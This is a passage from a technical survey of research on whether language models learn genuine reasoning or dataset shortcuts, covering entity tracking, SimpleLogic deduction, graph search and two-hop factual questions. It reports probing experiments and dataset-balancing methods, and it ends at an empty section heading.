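### One box, when the question arrives

These scores show that some models can answer, but not that they update a record of the boxes as they read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such a record inside CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on code.

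Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the last token before the answer. A global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held a given object, or that none did. A local probe predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. With 100 possible objects, a probe could score well by predicting "not present", so they counted only objects mentioned in the text.

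| Probe | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Global: which box holds the object | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Local: is the object in the box asked about | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

The model therefore had good information about one box but little about the others. A third set of probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the model had kept some information about the rest of the passage.

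Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole passage in parallel, only after the question names a box. Probes could not find running contents in the activations for each operation. Probes for the chosen box's earlier contents also peaked around the same layers as probes for its final contents. They should have worked best in earlier layers if the model had updated the contents one operation at a time, layer by layer.

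The information may have been present despite the low global score, because a linear probe could miss a record that the model stores in a more complicated form. A more powerful probe might find it, but would need a control task to check that it wasn't computing the locations itself.

### Removed from every box

To track an object being put into a box, the model used much the same mechanism as for static binding. Removal was different, because the model has to leave out an object that the text mentions.

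Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks the object as removed, with what they call a remove tag, and later ranks it lower among the possible answers. Probes detected this tag at the object's token and, even more accurately, at the box's token. When the researchers erased the direction the probes used at the object's token in early layers, the model listed the object again, but erasing it at the box's token had no effect on the removed object.

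The model therefore didn't appear to use the more readable copy of the tag. The effective copy belonged only to the object, so it recorded that the object was gone but not which box it had been removed from. This doesn't matter in Kim and Schuster's data, because each object exists only once and an object removed from one box can't be in another.

The mechanism therefore predicted errors that the original test could never reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three new situations. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model wrongly left out the object:

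| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0, then asks about Box 0. | 62 | 1 |

The first situation is a little unfair because the instruction is impossible and a reader might think the box number is a mistake. The other two use ordinary English, and CodeLlama failed on them more than half the time.

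Erasing the tag repaired 66% of CodeLlama's errors in the first situation and 73% in the second, which is good evidence that the tag caused many of them. It repaired only 24% in the third, where the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama's 1% in that situation suggests the larger model can somehow override the tag when an object comes back.

### When the text names what moves

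Li and colleagues' networks combined instructions across layers, but CodeLlama did not. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the box sentences name the objects. A reader can tell what moved and where it went from "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" alone, but would need to know the current order to tell this from "Swap the first and fourth objects."

A model can solve the basic box task without keeping a running record. The last sentence to name an object always says where that object is, or that it is gone. To list the contents of Box 1, a model could check the last mention of each object and keep those that ended in Box 1. Kim and Schuster had removed the answers that a model could guess, but this method gives the right answer on every input of the basic version.

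Tang and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture, and the two studies differ in other ways. Li and colleagues trained their networks specifically to compose permutations, while CodeLlama had learned from ordinary text and code. A direct test would be to repeat the probes on sentences that don't name the objects.

One version of Kim and Schuster's task already included sentences such as "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 5", which a model can't follow without working out what Box 3 holds. When they trained T5 on this version, it was no longer almost perfect, and nearly all its errors involved such sentences.

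Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, made every move take this form because they had concluded that the original was too easy, as most of its sentences name the items. They wanted to know how many layers a transformer needs to follow a chain of changes. They prove that following n changes takes at least log₂(n + 1) layers if each attention layer can only connect states that depend directly on each other. The parallel algorithm for three objects does not meet this condition, so the bound does not apply to it, and it needs only a fixed number of layers.

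They also designed an attention layer that follows a whole chain at once. If the matrix A records which positions each position attends to, then A² records connections of two steps, A³ of three, and so on. The new layer adds them all together, with less weight on longer paths. Here are the percentages of examples in which each network gave the contents of all the boxes correctly:

| Network | Original wording | Moves never name the objects |
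|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary layers | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| Five ordinary layers | 84.6 | 97.0 |
| One ordinary layer, one chain-following layer | 70.6 | 99.1 |

Every network scored higher on the version meant to be harder, probably because most of its examples also had fewer operations and half the boxes started empty. Comparing the two columns therefore can't show how much naming the objects helps. But the comparison within each column is fair, and the chain-following layer beat five ordinary layers only when the sentences didn't name what moved, which fits the conjecture.

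More natural text doesn't necessarily remove the rival. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaced the boxes with short stories in which people carry objects from place to place. It measured whether a model gave a higher probability to the right final location than to a wrong one. Pythia models' scores rose from 53.5% for the smallest to 89.6% for the largest, reaching human level at 410 million parameters. People averaged 79.3% on a comparable multiple-choice version.

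Accuracy held up when invented words replaced the objects' names, so the models weren't relying on where such objects usually belong. But the questions ask where a named object ended up, and a model could answer many of them by finding the last place the story connects with that object, without tracking its earlier locations.

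## Deduction and graph search: removing clues from the training data

A model can often tell where a named object ended up by finding the last sentence that mentions it. Deduction seems harder to solve with this kind of shortcut, because the answer depends on combining several statements. For example, concluding that Alice is brave requires all three of the statements "Alice is kind", "If kind, then calm" and "If calm, then brave". Finding a route through a set of one-way links is a similar problem, where each link corresponds to a rule and each route to a proof.

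Researchers have used deduction and graph search problems to test whether a transformer can learn to search. Many of the shortcuts in these problems are simple totals, which are harder to notice than a telltale word or position. For example, the number of rules in a problem can predict its answer quite well.

### A task that a hand-built network can solve

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested BERT, an early transformer language model, on a class of problems they call SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts and rules about Alice, then asks whether a further statement, the query, follows from them. For example:

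- Fact: Alice is kind.
- Rules: If kind, then calm. If calm, then brave. If calm and tall, then proud.

The query "Alice is brave" is true. "Alice is proud" counts as false because nothing proves that she is tall. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't matter, and up to four times as many rules. Each rule has one to three conditions.

The intended mechanism is forward chaining. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions it has already proved, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The depth of a true query is the number of rounds its shortest proof needs, which is two for "brave". Depths in SimpleLogic range from 0 to 6.

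Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT can carry out forward chaining by setting its weights by hand. The first layer turns each rule into a vector that lists its conditions and its conclusion, each with a truth value. Each later layer then performs one round:

1. Three attention heads, one per condition, look for places where the same adjective is a conclusion or a fact, and copy its truth value. The copy is slightly inexact, at 0.8 to 1 for true and 0 to 0.2 for false.
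2. The multi-layer perceptron adds the three values and marks the rule's conclusion as true if they come to at least 2.4. Three true conditions always reach that total, while two true and one false reach at most 2.2.

A network with n layers can handle n − 2 rounds this way, so the 12-layer BERT can handle 10. The hand-built version answered every problem correctly. If training fails to produce this procedure, it can't be because BERT is too small.

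### The same problems in different proportions

Choosing SimpleLogic problems uniformly at random would give a poor training set, since over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other samplers:

- Rule-priority picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and works out the answer by forward chaining.
- Label-priority first marks each adjective true or false at random, then adds facts and rules that agree with those marks.

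Zhang and colleagues state that both samplers can produce every problem in SimpleLogic. The pseudocode for label-priority seems to cover slightly fewer. It can't produce a problem in which the only proof of "proud" combines "kind", a fact, with "calm", which follows from "kind". But rule-priority can produce every problem that label-priority can, so a network that had learned to reason by training on rule-priority data should have done well on problems from both samplers.

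They trained one copy of BERT on each kind of data, using 560,000 problems split equally among the seven depths. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
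| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well whichever sampler produced the problem, so neither network had learned it. A network trained on a mixture of both kinds scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture, but 55.2% on a variant of label-priority that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can make more statements provable without making any others unprovable, a property logicians call monotonicity. A randomly chosen query is therefore more likely to be true when a problem has more rules.

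In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for about half the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A network could therefore do well on problems with many rules just by counting the rules.

The number of facts predicts the answer in the same way. The average number of adjectives per statement is another clue, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one.

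Zhang and colleagues argue that such clues are inherent in logical reasoning and will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid them. Monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee this, because it only compares a problem with the same problem plus a rule. A dataset contains different problems, and how they differ depends on the sampler. Label-priority picks the number of rules independently of the truth values, so the two should be almost unrelated. Zhang and colleagues still found that label-priority problems with more rules had true answers more often. Perhaps this correlation arose when they selected equal numbers of problems at each depth.

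The link between rule counts and answers also differed in strength between samplers, which helps explain the poor transfer. A network that has learned the link in one dataset will misjudge answers in another.

### Balancing one clue

To remove the rule count as a clue, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until half the answers were true at each number of rules. They also wanted to keep the original spread of rule counts, which meant generating many extra problems. Of 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 had false answers, so a balanced set could keep just 339. They balanced only problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data, and even this required generating ten times as many problems as they needed. Going up to 110 rules would have required more than a hundred times as many.

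At depth 6, the network trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, up from 57.3%, but still got almost a third of them wrong.

The original network's score at depth 6 fell from 95.5% on ordinary rule-priority data to 88.3% on the balanced version. Zhang and colleagues say that only its use of the rule count can explain this. However, the score of the network trained on balanced data also fell, from 97.0% to 94.4%, so the balanced problems may be somewhat harder. The rule count probably explains most, but not all, of the original network's drop.

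### Whether every clue can be removed

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many clues together is computationally infeasible. If a share p of the problems with a given property are true, and p is more than half, a balanced set can keep only 2(1 − p) of them. The designer must therefore generate 1 ÷ 2(1 − p) times as many. Combining clues pushes p towards 1:

| What the network could count | Share of answers that are true | Problems to generate for each one kept |
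|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, and 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per statement | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Part of this growing difficulty is unavoidable for any task. Enough properties taken together identify a single problem, which has only one right answer, so balancing the dataset cannot stop those properties from predicting it. A designer only needs to remove the clues that are both easier to learn than the intended mechanism and accurate enough to replace it.

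Removing clues this way also takes a lot of computation because the designer generates problems first and then discards most of them. The designer could instead ask two queries about each set of facts and rules, one provable and one not. Half the answers for every set would then be true, so no property of the facts and rules alone could predict the answer, even a property nobody has thought of. Forward chaining finds all the provable statements at once, so the second query would take almost no extra computation. The designer would only have to discard the sets in which everything is provable.

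Pairing would leave clues that involve the query itself. A statement that is the conclusion of ten rules is more likely to be provable than one that is the conclusion of a single rule, again because of monotonicity. Pairing easily removes a vast number of clues, but unlike Dong's parity task, it can't guarantee that every partial clue is worthless.

### A path with one real decision

In graph search, the problem consists of points, called vertices, and one-way links between them, called edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple version, the path-star task. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central vertex. The network reads the edges in random order, along with the centre and the vertex at the end of one arm, and must write out the path between the two. For example:

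- Edges: E→F, S→A, B→C, D→E, A→B, S→D
- Start: S. Goal: F.
- Answer: S D E F

The only choice is whether to go from S to A or to D. Working backwards from the goal, F, shows that D is correct, because only E leads to F, only D leads to E, and only S leads to D.

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which they predict each token of an answer after reading the correct tokens before it. When the network predicts E, it has already read D, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at D. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. This lookup always gives the right next node once the path has started correctly, but it doesn't help with the first step.

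The researchers trained transformers and a Mamba model on 200,000 graphs of one shape until the networks were perfect on the training data. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks chose the correct arm only as often as random guessing would. When given a randomly chosen neighbour of S as the start of the answer, almost every network followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

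Two changes to the training support this explanation. Networks that wrote the path backwards, from goal to start, learned the task easily because each step was then a single lookup. Other networks received blank tokens in place of the correct earlier vertices, and some of these networks learned to solve the smaller graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cheat removes most of the training signal for the backward search. Once the network can predict the later vertices by lookup, it can learn the search only from the first vertex. One wrong step in the search usually gives the wrong first vertex, so training doesn't reward getting most of the steps right. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from that vertex alone grows exponentially with the number of steps.

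### Fixed lengths and missing practice

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) trained networks to predict only the first vertex after the start, which makes the cheat impossible. The networks still failed, so the cheat doesn't directly prevent learning, and the first vertex is hard to learn by itself.

Frydenlund also found a positional shortcut. All the arms have the same length, so the goal always comes at the same place in the answer. The network soon learned to copy it there, before it could predict the vertices in between. If the edges of each arm stay together and in order, the network can use a different positional shortcut, which is to find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of tokens to the start of that arm.

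To discourage accidental correlations, Frydenlund repeated each training graph with a different goal, much like posing two queries about one set of rules. On graphs with five arms and fully shuffled edges, this raised the share of successful training runs from 18% to 100% for one network that could attend to the whole input. Networks that could attend only to earlier tokens, as most language models do, never succeeded with fully shuffled edges.

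*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that these networks can learn the task too, after small changes to their training. One change was to hide some of the correct earlier vertices or replace them with random ones. To predict a vertex whose predecessor is hidden, the network has to follow two or more edges, which gives it practice at parts of the full search. Every method became less reliable as the graphs grew.

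Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested that the failure reflects a wider weakness of next-token prediction that might also affect planning a story. Frydenlund calls that conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The path-star task is difficult partly because it contains a single hard decision and no easier ones from which a model could learn it. Similarly, in Reddy's experiments on labels, most networks could not learn the intended strategy once an easy guessing strategy was removed.

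### Graphs that require a long search

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used more varied graphs, without cycles. The network reads the edges, a start and a goal, and must name the next vertex on a path to the goal. One of their examples, written as a graph, is:

- mammal → has fur → sheds
- mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver
- bird → warm-blooded

If the start is "mammal" and the goal is "can shiver", the answer is "warm-blooded". The lookahead is the number of steps a network must search to be sure of its choice, which is 2 in this example. It is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest competing path, whichever is shorter, because a network can also choose by ruling out every other branch.

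A network could get this example right without searching. "Warm-blooded" has two incoming edges and "has fur" has one, so a rule that always picks the neighbour with more incoming edges would work.

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. The naive method puts the vertices in order and gives each one up to four randomly chosen parents from those before it. Most of the resulting graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur, even with 41 vertices. The star method produces path-star graphs, but with varying numbers and lengths of arms. The balanced method controls the lookahead directly:

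1. Choose a lookahead L, with every value equally likely, and build a chain of L edges from start to goal.
2. Add other branches from the start, each L or L + 1 edges long, so that the branch with the goal doesn't stand out by its length.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edges.
4. Add further vertices with up to three parents and three children each, favouring vertices that already have many edges. Without these, every vertex would have at most one incoming edge.
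5. Shuffle the vertices' names, so that a name reveals nothing about its place in the graph.

As described, the fourth step can also create a shorter route to the goal, so some graphs may need less search than L suggests.

They trained a small six-layer transformer on 883 million newly generated examples from each method. The transformer trained on naive graphs had low accuracy on long searches, even at a lookahead of 5, which it had occasionally seen in training. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three kinds.

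Another network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12. It could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

### How the network searches

High accuracy on three kinds of graph is good evidence that the networks don't rely on a simple clue, but Saparov and colleagues also examined the networks' internal computations. They altered individual attention weights to find those that affected the answer, then changed the names or positions of vertices in the input to see what information each of those attention steps used. By linking the steps from input to output, they could reconstruct how the network reached a particular answer.

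The reconstructions point to an algorithm they call path merging. The network keeps, for each vertex, a record of which other vertices it can reach. In each layer, a vertex copies the record of another vertex at the edge of its own reach. On the chain A→B→C→D→E, for instance:

1. A starts by knowing that it can reach B, and C knows that it can reach D.
2. A copies B's record and learns that it can reach C. In the same layer, C copies D's record and learns that it can reach E.
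3. A copies C's record and learns that it can reach D and E.

The distance can double with each layer, much as in the associative algorithm that Li and colleagues found for rearranging objects. The network does this for all vertices at once and can also work backwards from the goal.

Saparov and colleagues found that path merging explained almost all the examples they examined in the trained networks, and they didn't find it in an untrained one. However, their analysis discarded attention steps that fitted neither path merging nor a related kind of copying, so the networks may also have used other methods, as the researchers acknowledge.

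The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 had learned a genuine search procedure, but it worked only up to a lookahead of 14. The reconstructions also suggest why its range was limited. Its vertices often merged smaller records than they could have. The network's six layers were more than it needed for the training graphs, so training did not require it to merge as efficiently as possible.

### Failure on larger graphs

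The search was hard to learn even without shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different maximum sizes, with 14 random starting points for each size. As the maximum size grew, the share of networks that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data fell almost to zero. BERT, by contrast, did well on its SimpleLogic training distribution and failed only on other distributions.

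With graphs capped at 31 vertices, larger networks found a mediocre solution sooner but had no clear advantage in finding the right one. When networks could write out intermediate steps, a constant number of layers was enough, but they still struggled as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training won't teach future transformers to search. Their experiments can't establish this, because they used small networks trained from scratch.

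### Does the balanced generator refute the earlier claim?

Saparov and colleagues cite SimpleLogic as a case in which transformers relied on heuristics, and present their own result as evidence that carefully designed data can prevent this. Their result refutes the broad conclusion that clues in the data will always stop a network from learning to reason, because their network learned to search, did well on graphs from other generators, and contained an algorithm that explains its success.

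It doesn't refute the narrower claim that nobody can remove every clue, and the balanced graphs probably still contain some. Adding an edge never removes a route, so a neighbour with many outgoing edges is a little more likely to lead to the goal. But counting edges would not give near-perfect accuracy on long searches, and training penalises the network whenever the count gives the wrong answer. The generator therefore removed enough clues that the network does better by learning to search.

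The tasks also differ in ways that favour the graphs:

- SimpleLogic asks whether a proof exists, so anything that makes proofs more common is a clue to the answer. In Saparov and colleagues' task, the goal is always reachable and the network has to choose between branches. The total number of edges says nothing about which branch is right.
- A SimpleLogic rule can need three conditions at once, while an edge has only one. Saparov and colleagues did repeat their experiment with sentences in place of edges and got similar results, but those sentences also had single conditions.
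- BERT saw 560,000 problems repeatedly. The graph networks saw hundreds of millions of new ones.

None of these studies applied a balanced generator to SimpleLogic, so we can't tell how much of the success came from removing clues and how much from the easier task or the additional data. Frydenlund suggests that the graph networks also succeeded because their task differed subtly from the path-star task, which let them learn the search in parts. That explanation would fit balanced training, which includes short searches as well as long ones.

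### Leaving the clue in the data

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, that a network can learn the intended mechanism even when an obvious clue remains. They trained networks on another yes-or-no question, whether each pair of vertices in an undirected graph has a path between them. As in SimpleLogic, more links make positive answers more common, so a network can guess that two vertices are connected if both have many edges.

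Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 vertices were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But they almost never got a whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains or two separate, densely linked groups. In the densely linked groups, each vertex has many edges but can't reach the half of the vertices that are in the other group.

Ye and colleagues traced the problem to graphs that the network could not solve by the intended mechanism. In a simplified transformer, they prove that each layer can triple the distance over which the network detects a connection, so L layers reach 3^L steps and no further. Two layers reach 9. The training data push the network in different directions:

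- If two vertices are connected by a path longer than the limit, following edges fails to find it. Guessing from the number of edges can still give the right answer, so training strengthens the guess.
- If two vertices are not connected, guessing from the number of edges can wrongly link them, so training weakens the guess.

The remedy is to leave out graphs with paths that are too long. Ye and colleagues retrained the standard two-layer transformer using only random graphs in which no two connected vertices were more than 9 steps apart. It could now handle the two separate chains, whose ends were exactly 9 steps apart. The number of edges was still a clue in the remaining graphs, but the network no longer needed it. Including a small share of graphs with longer paths did little harm. Networks trained only on very easy graphs failed on longer paths that they should have been able to follow.

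The proofs assume, among other things, that the weights are never negative, though the experiments did not enforce this. The explanation also doesn't carry over directly to SimpleLogic. BERT had enough layers for proofs of depth 10, and no training problem was deeper than 6, yet BERT still relied on clues. Keeping problems within a network's capacity can therefore help, but it isn't always enough.

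### Learning from a single graph shape

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer can learn to search every directed graph of a given size by training on a single graph shape. The network performs depth-first search, moving to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise going back a step. It writes down each vertex as it goes, and this record shows where it has been, so it never has to plan a whole path at once.

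The training graph has one vertex with several dead-end neighbours and a short chain leading to it. Only the names of the vertices change between examples. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the trained network eventually output a correct move in all 64,325 test situations. These came from 300 random graphs, some of which had cycles.

Data this narrow seems likely to allow shortcuts. In every training graph, for example, all the dead ends lead back to the same busy vertex. The proof works because the network has few other solutions it could learn. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer, which records the previous token, and most of the second. Training adjusts only what two attention heads attend to, and the symmetry of the data and the starting weights reduces this to eight numbers. Saparov and colleagues used a balanced generator to prevent shortcuts, whereas here the restrictions on the network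 largely do so. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn the same search from the same data.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that more layers can let a network look further ahead before each move. With suitable weights, a network with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 3 steps for four layers, 5 for five and 9 for six. The proof that training finds the right weights covers only the two-layer network, which doesn't look ahead.

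## Two-step factual questions: answers guessed from word frequency

A two-step factual question requires the model to recall links from its training, whereas the graph tasks list every link in the prompt. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model should first retrieve the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. They call the reasoning latent if the model answers without writing out the intermediate step.

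Two frequency shortcuts lead to the same answer:

- "Yoko Ono" may simply be a popular answer to questions about a performer's spouse, so the model can ignore the song.
- Her name may often appear near "Imagine" in the training text, so the model can go straight from the song to her.

The designer of a generated task can balance such statistics, as with the rule counts in SimpleLogic, but can't change how often real names appear together in a model's existing training data. Researchers have therefore either discarded questions that might be guessable from these frequencies or taught models invented facts.

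### Deleting part of the question

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then screened the questions separately for each of six models:

1. Delete the first entity, which leaves "The spouse of the performer is". If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may be guessing a popular name.
2. Delete the first relation, which leaves "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may be relying on a link between her and the song.
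3. Discard the question if the model gets either shortened version right.

This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. To study successes, Biran and colleagues kept only questions where the model could also name the bridge entity when asked directly. To study failures, they required the model to know both facts separately.

The filter can discard a genuine success. "Imagine" strongly suggests Lennon even without the word "performer", so a model might still retrieve him first when answering the second shortened question. The filter can also miss a memorised answer that the model gives only when it sees the full question. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, point out that the filter doesn't control for whether the two facts occurred together in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

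Biran and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity inside the models. They took the activation at the last token of "Imagine" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe whatever the activation represents. The description named the bridge entity in 46–75% of the correct cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 8 on average. The final answer became readable later, at about layer 17 at the end of the question, which fits the intended mechanism.

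However, the bridge entity was also readable in 41–78% of the incorrect cases. Biran and colleagues suspect that the model often finishes the first step too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers for the second step. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, but that figure is an upper limit because it counts a question as corrected if any of the many possible choices of layers worked.

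Some correct answers show no sign of the bridge entity. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) translated each layer's activations in Llama 3 3B into words. The English antonym appeared before the answer when the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, but the director never appeared when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. Most individual answers either clearly showed the intermediate step or clearly lacked it, and this had little to do with the model's accuracy.

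The direct route is not necessarily a frequency shortcut. Khandelwal and Pavlick found it mostly on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the model's vector for the input brings it close to the model's vector for the answer.

### Excluding names that occur together

A stricter filter searches the training text. SOCRATES, a dataset from November 2024, has 7,232 questions whose first and last entities never appear together in the training corpora that its designers could search. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The designers also removed questions that models could answer by guessing.

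Accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When the models knew both separate facts, the best ones answered about 80% of questions correctly if the bridge was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. OLMo provides particularly clean evidence of latent reasoning because its training data is public. During training, it began to reason latently on questions whose first and last entities did not occur together in that data.

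Some of the earlier successes on real facts were therefore genuine. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) interpret the evidence similarly in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. In their reading, memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success on ordinary two-step questions.

Searching for names is imperfect because the companies behind the largest models don't publish their training text, so a designer has to search public text and hope it is similar. A search for "Yoko Ono" also misses a document that calls her "Lennon's widow". Two names that never occur together are also more likely to be obscure, so a model may fail because it hasn't learned the facts well. Checking each fact separately only partly solves this, since a model might answer a direct question about a fact but not recall it reliably enough to answer a longer question that depends on it.

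The search can also discard too much, because a model may not use a shortcut that its training text offers.

### Inventing the facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the search by inventing facts that could not have been in any model's training data. They made up 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o.

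For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-step question, such as the birth city of Russ's spouse, with its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts, in up to 30 wordings, and the two-step questions served as the test.

The models did well on the test when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once. In the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure it, the loss on the right answers was nearly the same as on answers shuffled between questions, so these models had not even learned to give the right answer a higher probability.

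The result changed with the way the models got the facts:

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | Chance |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | Above chance |
| Both invented, stated in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% |

The second row is weak evidence of reasoning. If Russ, Hay and Showing appear in one document, the model can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, the shortcut that SOCRATES was built to exclude. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. Adding unrelated facts between the two facts sometimes lowered accuracy, though the loss stayed better than chance. Guessing among the cities mentioned in the document could also beat chance, so a fair test would compare the model with that kind of guess.

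The third row tests a different ability, because the model can attend to both facts in the prompt, much as in the graph tasks, and doesn't have to recall either.

The last row is the most convincing. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as their favourite programming language or country of birth, then asked questions that also required facts about those real languages and countries. For example, the model learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language is Scala, then had to say who created her favourite language. No text could have linked her to Scala's creator. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so 20% is a better result than it looks. One possible leak is that Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, which could help a model guess her country of birth, but not her favourite programming language.

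Balesni and colleagues also tried to fix the failure on fully invented chains. A model's layers run in order, so it can use the first fact to find the second only if it stores the first in an earlier layer. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. They forced the right order by training the early layers on the first facts and later layers on the second. This didn't help, and neither did training the model to represent the bridge entity when it read the question.

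### Did the models learn the facts unnaturally?

Invented facts remove the frequency shortcuts, but these models were trained on only two facts about Hay, whereas Lennon appears in thousands of contexts in a real model's training data. The failure might therefore reflect the fine-tuning more than a limit on latent reasoning.

Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the failure also occurs when the invented facts are part of pretraining. Karmim and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts, but almost no questions of the form "When was X's friend born?"

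Karmim and colleagues then added texts that combined two facts about some of the people. With the best mix of texts, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group who were left out of its later question-answering training. It correctly answered 1% of those about people who had never appeared in a combined text. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1% for everyone, and they suspect the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

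Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, narrowed the problem to the second step. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts written as symbols and on two-step questions that used only some of those facts. The network could eventually use a fact missing from those questions as the first step, but it never learned to use one as the second step.

In their explanation, the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question, and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they can't do if they have only ever converted answers into output. Sharing weights between the lower four and upper four layers solved the problem, because the layers that had learned the fact could then run a second time.

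This could explain why Llama 3 succeeded with Scala and failed with Hay. Its pretraining data may well have included many texts that used the creator of Scala as a second step, but stated Hay's birthplace only as an isolated fact.

However, fine-tuning causes part of the problem. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models changed facts about real people, such as a new country of citizenship, then asked who that country's head of state was. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B answered 30% of these two-step questions correctly, compared with 54% for the same questions with the original facts. The model could name the new country when asked directly, but in the two-step question, the activation that should have represented that country was no closer to it than before.

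Shi replaced that activation with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name. On fill-in-the-blank questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second step was largely intact. Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the activation towards the same target. With this change, and no two-step training questions, the model reached 71%, higher than its accuracy with its original facts.

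The method also improved results on Balesni and colleagues' mixture of invented and real facts. But the bridge was always an entity the model already knew, so the experiments don't show whether a model could combine two invented facts this way.

Shi found a further shortcut in MQuAKE, a widely used test of whether models can reason with changed facts. In most of the two-step questions that Shi used from it, the changed fact comes second, so the answer is the word the model has just learned to output. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81–89% on these questions, but only about 30% when the changed fact came first. The standard score combines both kinds of question, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 71% on it with Qwen2.5.

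### Newer models

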